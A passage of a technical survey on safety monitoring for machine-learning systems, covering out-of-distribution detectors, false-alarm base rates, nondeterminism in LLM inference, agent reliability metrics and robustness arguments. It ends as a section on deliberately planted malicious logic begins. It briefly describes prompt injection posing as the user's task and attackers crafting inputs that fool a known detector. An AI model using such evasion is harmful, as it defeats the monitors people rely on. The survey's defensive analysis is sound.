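The top right and bottom left cells show why the two ideas should be kept apart. Snow at noon exposes a gap in the training data, because the developer promised that the detector would work in those conditions. At dusk the detector may work well, but the car shouldn't be relying on it. Dario and colleagues hold that inputs from outside the ODD should never reach the model, even if it would handle them correctly. They use "OOD" only for unfamiliar inputs inside the ODD, unlike most machine-learning papers. Familiar inputs from outside the ODD are common in practice. About 36% of the training pictures in their runway dataset were outside the specified conditions.

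### How detectors score an input

A detector scores each input and rejects any whose score passes a threshold. Engineers usually set the threshold using familiar data, for example so that the detector rejects 5% of it.

The simplest score is the model's confidence. A classifier produces a number z for each class and converts these numbers into probabilities:

p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ exp(z_j)

The detector takes the largest probability, called the maximum softmax probability. If a classifier for cars, trucks and buses produces the numbers 5, 1 and 0, its largest probability is 98%. If it produces 2, 1.5 and 1, the largest is 51%, and a detector with a threshold of 80% rejects the picture.

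The weakness is that the probabilities must add up to 100% over the classes the model knows. As Li and colleagues explain, a low value means that the model is unsure which known label to choose, not that none of them fits. The model can confidently label a dog "truck" if the dog shares some features with trucks. An ordinary photograph with two objects can get a low value because both labels are right.

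A second type of detector measures distance in feature space. Features are the numbers that a network computes in its inner layers, usually taken from the last layer before the output. A common version works as follows:

1. Run the training pictures through the network and record their features.
2. Calculate the average features μ_c of each class, and the covariance matrix Σ, which describes how the features usually vary around those averages.
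3. For a new picture with features z, calculate its squared distance from each class, (z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c).
4. Reject the picture if even the nearest class is too far away.

The Mahalanobis distance gives more weight to a deviation in a feature that normally varies little. If two independent features have standard deviations of 1 and 10, a deviation of 5 adds 25 to the squared distance in the first feature but only 0.25 in the second.

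A network learns features that separate the known classes, but those features may not separate the known classes from anything else. Li and colleagues trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on dogs. The features of dogs overlapped heavily with those of cats because the network had not been trained to tell them apart.

Other detectors use statistics of the raw input. Dario and colleagues measure the brightness, saturation, entropy and amount of edges in each picture. They fit a curve to each property over the training set, cut off the extreme values, and reject a new picture if any property falls outside its range. If each range excludes 1% of familiar pictures and the properties are independent, the detector rejects 1 − 0.99⁴ ≈ 3.9% of familiar pictures. Such a detector can catch heavy fog, but it can miss an unfamiliar object in good light, such as a dog, because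 the picture's brightness and edges are ordinary.

Another approach is to train a generative model that estimates how probable each input is, and to reject the improbable ones. Li and colleagues give a simple example of why this can fail. Familiar inputs are numbers drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and unfamiliar inputs come from one with mean 2 and the same standard deviation. A perfect model of the familiar data assigns −2 and 2 the same probability density, although an input of −2 is almost certainly familiar. It rates a random unfamiliar number as less probable than a random familiar one 86% of the time. A badly wrong model centred far to the left rates larger numbers as less probable and ranks 92% of such pairs correctly.

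### AUROC and FPR@95

A standard measure of a detector is the fraction of pairs it puts in the right order, called the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. In the experiment with dogs, the distance detector had an AUROC of only 0.537.

AUROC covers all thresholds, but a detector in use has only one. Researchers therefore also report the false-positive rate at a true-positive rate of 95%, or FPR@95. In *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), which tests detectors for systems trained by trial and error, the choice between AUROC and FPR@95 changed which detector ranked first for one of nine kinds of anomaly.

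FPR@95 has two opposite meanings, because researchers disagree about which inputs are the "positives". Li and colleagues set the threshold so that the detector accepts 95% of familiar inputs, and report the share of unfamiliar ones that it wrongly accepts. Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026), in *Trust The Typical*, set it so that the detector catches 95% of harmful prompts, and report the share of safe prompts that it wrongly flags. With an FPR@95 of 20%, the two conventions describe quite different detectors:

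| Convention | Familiar or safe inputs rejected | Unfamiliar or harmful inputs accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | 5% | 20% |
| Ganguly and colleagues | 20% | 5% |

Li and colleagues tested confidence-based detectors on 14 image classifiers and found an average FPR@95 of over 60%, meaning the detectors accepted most unfamiliar pictures. For a language model that judges whether one sentence follows from another, the rate was above 92% for questions from one outside dataset and above 95% for another.

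Larger models help, though slowly. Li and colleagues estimated the best possible result by training a classifier on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar pictures. A real detector can't be trained this way because nobody has the unfamiliar pictures in advance. Even with a very large model pretrained on internet-scale data, the classifier fell more than 5 percentage points short of a perfect AUROC on a hard test.

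### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose 1% of a system's inputs are out-of-distribution (OOD), and a detector catches 95% of them while raising false alarms on 5% of familiar inputs. Out of 10,000 inputs, 100 are OOD, and the detector catches 95. It also flags 495 of the 9,900 familiar ones. Only 95 of its 590 alarms, or 16%, are correct.

*Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026), a study of detectors for AI-generated images, gives the general formula. If π is the share of inputs that the detector should flag, then

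share of alarms that are correct = π × detection rate / (π × detection rate + (1 − π) × false-alarm rate)

The same detector looks very different as the share of OOD inputs rises:

| OOD inputs | Correct alarms in 10,000 inputs | False alarms | Alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95 | 495 | 16% |
| 10% | 950 | 450 | 68% |
| 50% | 4,750 | 250 | 95% |

Laboratory tests often contain about as many unfamiliar inputs as familiar ones, so their results resemble the bottom row. Huang, Wan and Ou (2026), in *Prevalence Determines Precision*, measured the effect by checking an event detector's output against an official index. Results from two pools with many real events suggested that 95.5% of detections would be correct in a third pool, where real events were rarer. The measured figure was 18.3%. Detectors of hijacked AI agents have the same problem. *What Standard Evaluations Hide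 About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) reports that a detector with an AUROC of 0.879 produced 12.2 false alerts for every true one when 2% of runs contained an attack.

The false-alarm rate can also change with the mix of in-distribution classes, even without any OOD inputs. *Class-wise Thresholding for Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) points out that a single threshold produces different false-alarm rates for different classes. Suppose a detector wrongly flags 2% of cars and 12% of cyclists as OOD. If 70% of the road users in a test are cars and 30% are cyclists, the overall rate is 5%. On a cycle route with 20% cars and 80% cyclists, it is 10%.

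A video system needs an especially low false-alarm rate. At ten frames per second, a 5% rate means an average of one false alarm every two seconds. Waiting for three flagged frames in a row helps less than it might seem, because neighbouring frames are nearly alike and a false alarm on one is likely to recur on the next.

The detector can still be useful despite these figures. In the first example, it accepts 9,410 of the 10,000 inputs, and only 5 of those are OOD, so it reduces the OOD share of the inputs reaching the rest of the system from 1% to about 0.05%. Whether this reduction is worth 495 false alarms depends on the consequences of each alarm and on how many mistakes the model would have made on the flagged inputs.

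### The argument against OOD detection as a target

Guérin and colleagues think that a safety monitor should aim to catch wrong answers, whether or not the input is familiar. They call the set of inputs that a model f gets right its scope:

D_f = {x : f(x) = correct answer for x}

An input is out of model scope if the model gets it wrong. Researchers use out-of-distribution (OOD) detection as a substitute for finding these inputs because they expect models to do well on familiar data and badly on everything else. But models often generalise to unfamiliar inputs, as one network did with many brightened pictures, and rejecting those inputs discards correct answers. Models also make mistakes on familiar inputs, and a detector that accepts everything familiar won't catch those mistakes.

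To test how much this matters, Guérin and colleagues took three image datasets as the familiar data and paired each with nine OOD sets. Three contained new classes, three altered pictures (brighter, blurred or pixelated), and three adversarial attacks. With two types of network, this gave 54 scenarios. The researchers knew which pictures were OOD, so they could simulate a perfect OOD detector and count how many of the network's errors it caught.

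Even with new classes, where every answer on an OOD picture is wrong, the perfect detector missed more than 7% of the errors in most scenarios. With altered pictures and attacks, it missed a larger share and also rejected many correct answers. Guérin and colleagues also compared six real detectors, and the one that caught the most errors did not stand out at finding OOD inputs.

The 7% probably understates the problem for a system in use. A network with 93.7% accuracy on familiar pictures, tested on 1,000 familiar pictures and 1,000 from new classes, makes 63 errors on the first group and 1,000 on the second, so a perfect OOD detector catches 94% of all errors. If only 100 of 10,000 inputs come from new classes, the network makes 100 errors on those and about 624 on the familiar ones, and the perfect detector catches only 14% of the total.

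Scoring monitors on errors requires defining what counts as an error. This is easy for a classifier, but *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (2023) points out that estimates of quantities such as position are never exactly right, so engineers must first decide "how bad is too bad". It proposes designing the controller to tolerate errors up to a stated bound, then using an out-of-distribution detector to predict when the model's errors will exceed that bound.

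The phrase "out of model scope" has a second meaning. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) applies it to pictures that don't activate the internal features on which the model's answer should depend. By that definition, a picture can be out of scope even if the model happens to answer correctly.

Li and colleagues accept the goal of OOD detection, which is to find inputs from another distribution, but argue that detectors based on confidence or features don't measure whether an input comes from one. They also warn that training for detection can make a model worse. When they trained a network to give uncertain predictions on varied outside pictures, it became better at detecting most new classes, but its accuracy on pictures with a changed appearance fell by more than 10%. A team concerned about fog is therefore usually better off training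 the model to handle foggy pictures than detecting and rejecting them. Detection is more useful for new classes, because a model can't learn to classify dogs unless someone adds dogs to its list of categories.

### When to reject an input as a precaution

One reply to Guérin and colleagues is that a correct answer on an unfamiliar input is weak evidence that the model can be trusted there. *Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications* argues that every finite training set is incomplete, so a model may make unforeseen errors on any new input. It also says that an input shouldn't count as in distribution if only one exact set of parameters handles it properly. Retraining the model might make the correct answer wrong.

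Scoring a monitor on errors also requires labelled examples, which don't exist for inputs that nobody has collected. Guérin and colleagues recommend adding out-of-distribution examples to the test set, which helps with the kinds of input that people anticipated. A precautionary rule can sometimes cover the kinds they didn't.

Rejecting an input is only useful if the system can do something safer instead. *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?* (2021) suggests handing the decision to a person or a more conventional program, but cautions that rejecting too many familiar inputs makes a system too passive. A hospital can ask a radiologist to look at an unusual scan, but *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (2024) observes that a car on a motorway can't pause its perception until its images look normal again.

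*Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues, 2022) provides three measures for weighing this trade-off. Safety gain is the hazard that a monitor removes, residual hazard is the hazard that remains, and availability cost is the useful work lost. If all of a classifier's errors are equally serious, these measures are, respectively, the shares of inputs on which the monitor catches an error, misses an error, or rejects a correct answer.

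Suppose the model in the base-rate example is wrong on 40 of the 100 OOD inputs and on 99 of the 9,900 familiar ones. If the detector's alarms don't depend on whether the answer is right within either group, the results are:

| | OOD inputs | Familiar inputs | Total | Share of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors caught (safety gain) | 38 | 5 | 43 | 0.43% |
| Errors missed (residual hazard) | 2 | 94 | 96 | 0.96% |
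| Correct answers rejected (availability cost) | 57 | 490 | 547 | 5.47% |

The system rejects about 13 correct answers for each error it avoids. This is worthwhile if an error does more than 13 times as much harm as an unnecessary rejection, as it may when a rejection only means that a radiologist takes a second look. If each rejection makes a car brake hard in traffic, false alarms also create hazards, and the tradeoff is a bad one. Most of the remaining errors are on familiar inputs, so a better OOD detector would hardly reduce them.

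### Natural adversarial examples and the place of attacks

Hendrycks and colleagues call ordinary photographs that fool a model "natural adversarial examples", a name that wrongly suggests an adversary. *Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues, 2019) classifies such examples as unintended failures, along with distributional shifts and common corruptions, and classifies inputs altered by an attacker as intentional ones.

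When a model misclassifies a photograph and no one intended the failure, the analyst still has to decide whether the cause is external or internal. If the photograph shows something unlike the training data, such as a familiar animal in a very odd pose, the analyst can record an external cause. If the training set contains many similar pictures, the failure is an in-distribution error caused by a weakness in the model. If someone searches a collection of such photographs for one that gets past a content filter, the same photograph becomes part of an attack.

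Researchers disagree more openly about where adversarial inputs belong:

| Source | Classification of adversarial inputs |
|---|---|
| Guérin and colleagues | One of three kinds of OOD input |
| Ganguly and colleagues | OOD "by definition" |
| Ferreira and colleagues | Deliberately modified in-distribution data |
| Dario and colleagues | A source of in-distribution errors |

These four papers disagree partly because they measure familiarity in different ways. Rivalry between schools can't be the whole explanation, since Guérin, Delmas and Guiochet co-wrote three of them. Changing each pixel by a few brightness steps leaves a picture's overall brightness and edges almost the same, so the picture is familiar by raw statistics. But the same change may push the network's internal features far from those of any training picture.

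An adversarial prompt can be ordinary prose, such as a prompt injection that poses as part of the user's task. Ganguly and colleagues reason that an adversarial prompt must depart from natural language to exploit a weakness. This may hold for strings of strange symbols, but it is too strong as a definition. An attacker who knows which detector a system uses can also search for inputs that fool the model but that the detector scores as normal.

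Recording intent and familiarity separately is safer. Tape put on a stop sign to mislead a classifier is an intentional hazard whether or not a detector scores it as unfamiliar. The score shows only whether that detector might catch it.

### Language models and unknown training data

Most companies don't publish the training data of their language models, so an outsider usually can't show that a prompt is unlike anything in it. Researchers have found several workarounds, each with a drawback.

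One way to test a model on out-of-distribution inputs is to train a small model from scratch. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) used simple stories that another model had written with almost no spelling mistakes, then introduced typing errors into a chosen share of the words. The errors were certain to be new to the model. Commercial models have seen many typing errors, however, so the result may not carry over to them.

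Vision-language models answer questions about images. In *OODBench*, Lin, Bai and colleagues (2026) look for images that these models probably learned poorly. They use two other models, CLIP and BLIP-2, to score how well each object's name fits the image. An object that is barely connected to the main scene or has an unusual form tends to get a low score. The benchmark has about 40,000 yes-or-no questions on whether an object is present, and its hard part contains cases that both scoring models flagged.

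Most of the ten models tested, which included GPT-4o and other models now out of date, lost 20% to 30% accuracy on the hard cases. Their main error was overlooking objects, which is the more dangerous mistake for a car. For open models, Lin and colleagues also compared the benchmark material with training data and estimated that the overlap was negligible. For closed models, they inferred that the pictures were out-of-distribution because accuracy fell by a similar amount. This inference is weak because accuracy also falls on familiar but difficult pictures, so the benchmark is better evidence of the closed models' errors than of gaps in their training data.

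A team can also define which inputs are familiar for its own service, without reference to the model's training data. Ganguly and colleagues collected about 40,000 safe prompts and used three text encoders to turn each into a list of numbers. Their detector, which needs no harmful examples, compares a new prompt with its nearest neighbours among the safe ones and flags it if the pattern is unusual. On two collections of offensive language, it caught 95% of the offensive prompts while wrongly flagging 2.0% and 3.5% of safe ones, compared with 75.2% and 61.7% for the best competing methods.

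Those collections consist of tweets, while the safe prompts are mostly requests to an assistant, so the detector may partly be separating tweets from requests. A test with harmless tweets would settle this. On OR-Bench, a set of harmless prompts that sound harmful, the detector reduced wrongful refusals by 75%. This is stronger evidence that it responds to more than style. Even with a false-alarm rate of 2%, most alarms can be false when harmful prompts are rare. If 1% of 10,000 prompts are harmful, the detector raises 95 correct alarms and 198 false ones.

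*SCOPE* (2026) rejects requests outside a language-model service's intended area, with a statistical guarantee on false rejections. The guarantee applies to a fixed model, layer and threshold, and assumes that future familiar requests resemble those used for calibration. If the supplier updates the model, or users start asking for something new after a product launch, the team has to recalibrate the detector.

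Broad training also changes which differences from the training data matter. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, explains that a language model may do well on a benchmark because the benchmark resembles its training data, then fail when the goal, the form of interaction or a hidden assumption changes. For example, a customer-service agent might understand every word of a conversation and still fail because a booking tool now returns prices without tax.

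Testers can check for such failures without access to the training data by changing one thing at a time. For example, they can run the same 200 bookings with the old and new price formats and count the correct totals. If 196 are correct with the old format and 150 with the new one, the change in format has exposed a problem, whether or not the training data contained something similar.

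## Measuring inconsistent behaviour and lack of robustness

To find internal, unintentional hazards, engineers repeat an input, or change it in a way that shouldn't matter, and check whether the output changes. If it does, they still have to work out whether the cause is in the model, the software that runs it or the chips.

### Three things called inconsistency

People call at least three kinds of behaviour inconsistent, and a system can pass a test for one and fail the others:

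| Behaviour | Example | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Different outputs for the same input | An airline's agent approves a refund request on three attempts out of five | Repeat the identical request |
| Different outputs for inputs that mean the same | The agent books the right flight for "Friday morning" and the wrong one for "Friday AM" | Reword the request |
| Outputs that contradict each other | A model gives a 70% chance of rain and a 50% chance of a dry day | Ask related questions and check the answers against a rule |

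The refund and flight examples come from *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. The rain forecasts show why repeating a request isn't enough. A model that always gives the same output for the same input would pass the repeat test and still give both forecasts. Testers can find contradictions without knowing the correct answer. The two probabilities add up to 120%, so at least one is wrong whether or not it rains.

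Researchers often count rewording as a test of robustness. The survey *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) uses "consistency" for repeated runs of one task and puts paraphrases, formatting changes and tool failures under "robustness". The choice of term affects any comparison between two test reports, but not the four-class table, where inconsistency and lack of robustness belong in the same cell.

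Dependability engineers use "inconsistent failure" in another sense, to mean a failure that different users see differently. An example is a broken speed sensor that sends 50 km/h to one controller and 80 km/h to another. A language model's failure is consistent in this sense if it gives everyone the same contradictory forecasts.

A system can be consistent and still be wrong, like a detector that misses every stop sign. Consistency can also be undesirable, as in a brainstorming tool, which would be of little use if it produced the same ideas every time.

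### Random choices and rounding

Language models vary partly because their developers want them to. At each step, the model computes a number z for every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word, and the software picks one at random according to the resulting probabilities. A setting called the temperature, T, controls how random the choice is:

p_k = exp(z_k / T) / Σ exp(z_j / T)

If two tokens have logits of 2 and 1, the software picks the more likely one 73% of the time at a temperature of 1 and 88% of the time at a temperature of 0.5. At a temperature of 0, it always picks the most likely token.

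A model should therefore repeat itself exactly at temperature zero, but many services don't. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) traces the variation to rounding. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions:

(0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ = 0

0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) = 0.1

A language model can give different responses to the same prompt even when it always picks the most probable token. Thinking Machines found that this happens because a server handles requests from many users in one batch, and its software splits up sums differently for different batch sizes. A busy server therefore produces slightly different numbers from a quiet one. If two tokens are almost equally probable, the difference can change which one ranks higher, and all the later text then follows from a different word. A common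 explanation is that parallel processors finish their parts of a sum in an unpredictable order, but repeating one large matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a graphics chip gives exactly the same result each time.

In one experiment, a Qwen3 model gave 80 different answers when prompted 1,000 times at temperature zero with "Tell me about Richard Feynman". The most common answer appeared 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City".

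Based on these figures, two answers picked at random would match word for word less than 8% of the time. This understates the model's consistency, because Queens is in New York City, so the first split didn't change any fact. Before testing, a team should decide whether it needs the same words or only the same answer.

When the researchers replaced the arithmetic with versions that add in the same order for every batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a separate test with a smaller model, the fix increased the time for 1,000 requests from 26 seconds to 42, although the researchers hadn't tried hard to optimise it.

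In a hazard record, the other users' requests are an external trigger, and arithmetic that depends on the batch size is the internal weakness that lets them change an answer. A tester who sends one request at a time to an otherwise idle server may never see the problem. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that the number and version of the graphics chips can also change a model's responses. The effect is strongest in models that write out long reasoning, because a rounding difference in an early token can change the reasoning that follows and the final answer.

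Without this variation, a model gives the same answer whenever a question is worded identically, but it still isn't robust, because adding a comma may change the answer.

### Faulty chips and faulty servers

Hardware faults can also change a model's output. A cosmic ray or a failing memory cell may flip one of the bits that store a weight, and the damage depends on which bit flips. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, flipping the lowest bit of a weight of 0.5 changes it to about 0.504, while flipping the highest bit of the exponent changes it to about 1.7 × 10³⁸.

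A defective processor can also get certain calculations wrong without reporting an error, a fault called silent data corruption. Error-correcting memory repairs most single flipped bits, but it can't correct a processor's wrong calculation. A checksum shows only whether the stored weights have changed. Engineers can find a defective processor by running the same inputs on several machines, with the same software and batch sizes, and comparing the outputs. Repeating the input on one machine may not reveal a damaged weight.

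Faults in the software that serves a model are harder to separate from ordinary variation. In August 2025, users complained that Claude's answers had got worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three overlapping faults:

| Fault | What went wrong | Requests affected |
|---|---|---|
| Routing error | Some requests went to servers configured for much longer prompts | 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first, 16% in the worst hour |
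| Output corruption | Misconfigured servers gave high probabilities to tokens that should be rare, such as Thai characters in an English answer | Some Opus 4, Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 requests over periods of four to nine days |
| Compiler bug | A shortcut for finding the most probable tokens sometimes returned the wrong ones | Some Haiku 3.5 requests, and possibly some for Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 |

The compiler bug appeared only with certain batch sizes and model configurations. Its appearance also depended on which operations ran before or after it and whether debugging tools were on. Engineers had unknowingly hidden it in December 2024 with a workaround for a related problem. They removed the workaround in August because they thought they had fixed the underlying cause, and this exposed the bug.

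Anthropic admits that it relied too much on noisy evaluations, and adds that Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. A rough calculation shows how an average can hide a routing fault. Suppose requests normally succeed 80% of the time, but only 60% when they go to the wrong server. If 0.8% of requests are misrouted, the overall success rate falls by 0.16 percentage points, well below the standard error of about 1.3 points for a benchmark of 1,000 requests. Even in the worst hour, the rate would have fallen by only 3.2 points.

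Some users were affected much more than these averages suggest. Once a request had gone to the wrong server, follow-up requests usually went there too. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, had at least one misrouted message, while others noticed nothing. This was an inconsistent failure in the dependability sense. Teams that monitor a service should therefore count affected users as well as affected requests, and compare results between servers. Anthropic has said it will run quality tests continuously on the systems that serve its customers, which should help catch faults that a laboratory copy of the model doesn't have.

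The fault may also be in the product built around the model. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026) traces a later set of complaints to three changes that affected Claude Code and two other products. The interface developers use to send requests directly to the model was unaffected, so tests through it would have found nothing wrong.

### Fragile features and careless labels

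A model can also be fragile because of what it learned. If nearly every stop sign in the training pictures stands on a grey metal pole, the detector may rely on the pole and miss a sign on a wooden post. Accuracy on held-out pictures won't reveal this if they show the same grey poles. A tester has to change only the suspected feature, for instance by recolouring the pole in 500 pictures, and count how many detections disappear.

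Inconsistent labels can teach a model to behave inconsistently. *Landscape of AI safety concerns* gives an example from its track detector for a driverless regional train, where one person labelling the pictures might mark only the metal rails while another marks the whole track structure. The study rates systematic mistakes like these as a greater concern than random ones, because neural networks can learn well despite random errors but are more likely to learn a wrong pattern from systematic ones.

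To measure the effect of labelling mistakes, the study proposes training the same type of model twice, once with accurate labels and once with deliberately damaged ones. Testers then compare the two models on separate pictures with accurate labels:

|score with accurate labels − score with damaged labels| ≤ ε

The team chooses the limit ε in advance. The comparison is informative about the real detector only if that detector was trained with the same setup, including the network design and weight initialisation.

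### Measures of agreement

A simple way to measure consistency is to run each task twice and count how often the results agree. If a system solves a task with probability p, and the runs are independent, two runs agree with probability

p² + (1 − p)²

Even coin flips agree half the time. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* therefore uses a scale on which pure chance scores 0 and complete agreement scores 1. Testers run each task several times, calculate the share of successes p̂, and average the following over all tasks:

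outcome consistency = (2p̂ − 1)²

With five runs, a task scores 1 if the system always or never solves it, 0.36 if it succeeds four times, and 0.04 if it succeeds three times. Using so few runs makes systems look more consistent than they are, because if every outcome were a coin flip, the average score would be 0.2 instead of 0. An earlier preprint of the paper misstated this calculation, so the conference version is the better reference.

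For rewording, the paper compares accuracy before and after:

prompt robustness = min(accuracy on reworded tasks / accuracy on original tasks, 1)

This ratio can stay near 1 even when many individual results change. Suppose an agent solves 80 of 100 tasks with the original wording. After rewording, it fails 10 of those but solves 10 that it failed before. The ratio is still 1, although the result changed on 20 tasks. Testers should therefore also report agreement task by task, and compare it with agreement between two runs of the original wording. If 20 results also change between those runs, the test provides no evidence that the rewording caused the changes.

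Another measure is the share of tasks that a system solves in all of k runs, written pass^k. It is easy to confuse with pass@k, the share that it solves at least once in k runs. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) gives the formula for a task when the runs are independent and each succeeds with probability p:

pass^k = p^k

Testers who have done n runs, with c successes, can estimate pass^k for a smaller k by counting how many groups of k runs contain only successes. *Bank-World* (2026), a test of agents on banking tasks, uses this method:

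estimated pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. With six successes in eight runs, 15 of the 28 possible pairs contain two successes, so the estimate of pass^2 is 54%. *Bank-World* warns that the estimate predicts future runs only if they are independent and the agent's configuration stays fixed.

### Two systems that average 80%

Suppose a company is choosing between two agents. Agent A solves each task with probability 0.8 on any given attempt. Agent B always solves the same 80% of the tasks and never solves the rest.

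| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Average success rate | 80% | 80% |
| Two runs of a task agree | 68% | 100% |
| All five runs succeed | 33% | 80% |
| At least one of five runs succeeds | 99.97% | 80% |
| Most of the five runs succeed | 94% | 80% |

Running each task twice is enough to show the difference between the agents, but running each task once is not, however many tasks the benchmark contains.

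Agent A is the better choice if the company can check results easily. For example, a programming team with good automatic tests can let Agent A try again until the code passes. Agent B is better if the company can recognise the tasks Agent B fails and give them to people. If the failures have nothing obvious in common, the company can't do that, but it can reproduce each one and look for the cause.

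Retrying a failed task is less attractive when the agent changes records as it works. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, tested agents on 507 business tasks, such as changing a booking or processing a refund, and checked the state of the database afterwards. They analysed 79,853 failed attempts by 12 models. In 67% of these, the agent had made a call that changes records, finished normally and received no explicit error from its last tool, so nothing in the conversation would have prompted anyone to try again. In 43% of the failures, the database contained changes that the task didn't call for, which someone would have had to undo before retrying.

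### Reliability results for AI agents in 2026

Real models differ in much the same way as Agents A and B. Li, Ko and colleagues ran 18 models 20 times on every task. Four of them gave these results:

| Model | Average success rate | Tasks with 20 successes | Tasks with no success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 241 | 106 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 128 | 45 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 231 | 147 |
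| Kimi K3 | 57.4% | 68 | 31 |

GPT-6 Astra and Kimi K3 have almost the same average, but GPT-6 Astra solved more than three times as many tasks in all 20 runs. Kimi K3 is closer to Agent A, since it solved all but 31 tasks at least once but few of them reliably. It solved 68 of the 507 tasks in every run, or 13.4%, but its published pass^20 is 17.6% because Li, Ko and colleagues give partial credit. A task with 19 successes in 20 runs counts as 0.95²⁰, or 36% of a task.

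Some of the variation may come from outside the models. A simulated user gives the agent details when asked, and its replies can differ from run to run. Li, Ko and colleagues also count connection errors and other system errors as failures. These choices are sensible for estimating how often a service will work, but an analyst should repeat some tasks with fixed replies before recording an internal weakness.

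Smaller tests also find large gaps between occasional and dependable success. In one setting of *Bank-World*, with 25 tasks and eight attempts at each, a Gemini model solved 19 tasks at least once but none on all eight attempts. An Opus model solved 17 at least once and 6 on all eight. *SWE Atlas* (2026), a test of coding agents, reports that scores fall by a factor of two to three when an agent must succeed in all three runs instead of at least one.

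Measurements of consistency can themselves be unstable. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) describes repeated runs of a Claude Sonnet agent on 87 tasks, in which individual runs succeeded 19.3% of the time. Of the 24 tasks that passed at least once, 12 passed five times in a row, whereas practically none would have done so if every task had been equally hard. The average therefore combined dependable successes with lucky ones. Results varied between runs on 25.3% of the tasks. When the researchers repeated 50 of the tasks in a separate campaign with the same configuration, results varied on 46% of them. A team should therefore repeat its consistency test before drawing strong conclusions from a small difference between models.

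*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* found that reliability improved only slightly as models became more capable. It tested 15 models released over the 24 months up to mid-2026, running each task in two benchmarks five times. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The paper suggests this is because larger models have more ways to solve a task, so their runs vary more. Most models handled tool failures and changed data formats well, but many had trouble when tasks were reworded. Agents also tended to take the same kinds of action in each run but in a different order, which makes their work harder to audit even when the result is right.

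The paper accepts that a model that solved every task would also be perfectly consistent, and so wouldn't need separate reliability tests, but it points out that current models are far from perfect on realistic tasks. When a model fails some tasks, its average score doesn't show whether the failures are predictable, as the results for GPT-6 Astra and Kimi K3 illustrate. The paper's figures may overstate reliability, because it set the temperature to zero wherever the model allowed it, and a company might choose a higher setting to get better answers.

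### Arguing that a detector is robust enough

An international standard, ISO/IEC 22989, defines robustness as the ability to maintain a level of performance "under any circumstances". No test can cover any circumstances, so someone has to choose the conditions and decide how much loss of performance to accept. *Landscape of AI safety concerns* shows how to do this for the track detector, which marks the pixels that belong to the track in each camera picture. It splits the claim of sufficient robustness into three smaller ones, each with a requirement that an assessor can mark as met or not met:

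| Claim | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Robustness against attacks isn't relevant to this use | Experts in safety, AI and railways approve a written argument |
| The detector is robust in the adverse conditions listed for its operation | Its score reaches the threshold for every condition |
| A search for further conditions has revealed no unknown weakness | Its score reaches a threshold on the examples from the search |

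The listed conditions are sensor noise, bad lighting, dirt or defects on the lens, bad weather, partly hidden track, and geometric changes to the picture. The study suggests a score based on intersection over union (IoU):

IoU = pixels correctly marked as track / pixels that are track, marked as track, or both

If the track covers 1,000 pixels, and the detector marks 900 of them plus 200 others, the IoU is 900 / 1,200, or 75%.

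Requiring a minimum score in every condition prevents strong results in one from hiding weak results in another. A detector that scored 88% in noise, 85% in poor light, 84% with a dirty lens and 61% in fog would average 79.5%, but it would fail a 75% threshold for each condition because of its score in fog. A minimum score also rules out detectors that perform equally badly in every condition, which a ratio of scores would not. A detector that scores 40% in both clear weather and fog has a perfect ratio of 1, but it is too inaccurate to use on a train.

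The study leaves the thresholds to experts, who should consider how likely and how serious each condition is. It gives no numbers or test results, so it illustrates how to argue that the detector is robust but does not show that it is. Pictures of some conditions are scarce, so the study proposes making them by altering real ones, which requires a further argument that the altered pictures are realistic. For synthetic pictures in general, the study calls for similar scores on real and synthetic data, and for similar patterns of activity inside the network.

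The study excludes attacks because of its risk analysis, and also because even academics question the benefit of testing and hardening models against them. The second reason is weak. Poor defences are a reason to doubt claims of protection, but they have no bearing on whether somebody will attack the train, so the exclusion depends on the risk analysis. Even with attacks excluded, the detector must still handle a tarpaulin that blows across the rails, because that falls under partly hidden track.

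Searching for unknown weaknesses can't prove that none exist. A team may find nothing because it searched only briefly, so the safety argument should describe how the team searched and for how long.

The requirements also don't cover whether the detector is steady from one frame to the next. If it scores 90% on nine frames and 0% on the tenth because it loses the track, its average is still 81%. At ten frames per second, a train travelling at 100 km/h covers about 3 metres during one lost frame and 28 metres during ten lost frames in a row. Scattered and consecutive losses can give the same average over a journey, so the team should set a limit on how many frames in a row the detector may lose.

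## Finding hazards placed inside the system on purpose

The internal, intentional class covers harmful behaviour that someone hides in a system for later. Avizienis and colleagues call software of this kind malicious logic. Developers can plant it before release as a Trojan horse, a logic bomb or a trapdoor, and viruses and worms can bring it in afterwards. The three older devices have close counterparts in learned systems:

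| Device | What it does in conventional software | Counterpart in a learned system |
|---|---|---|
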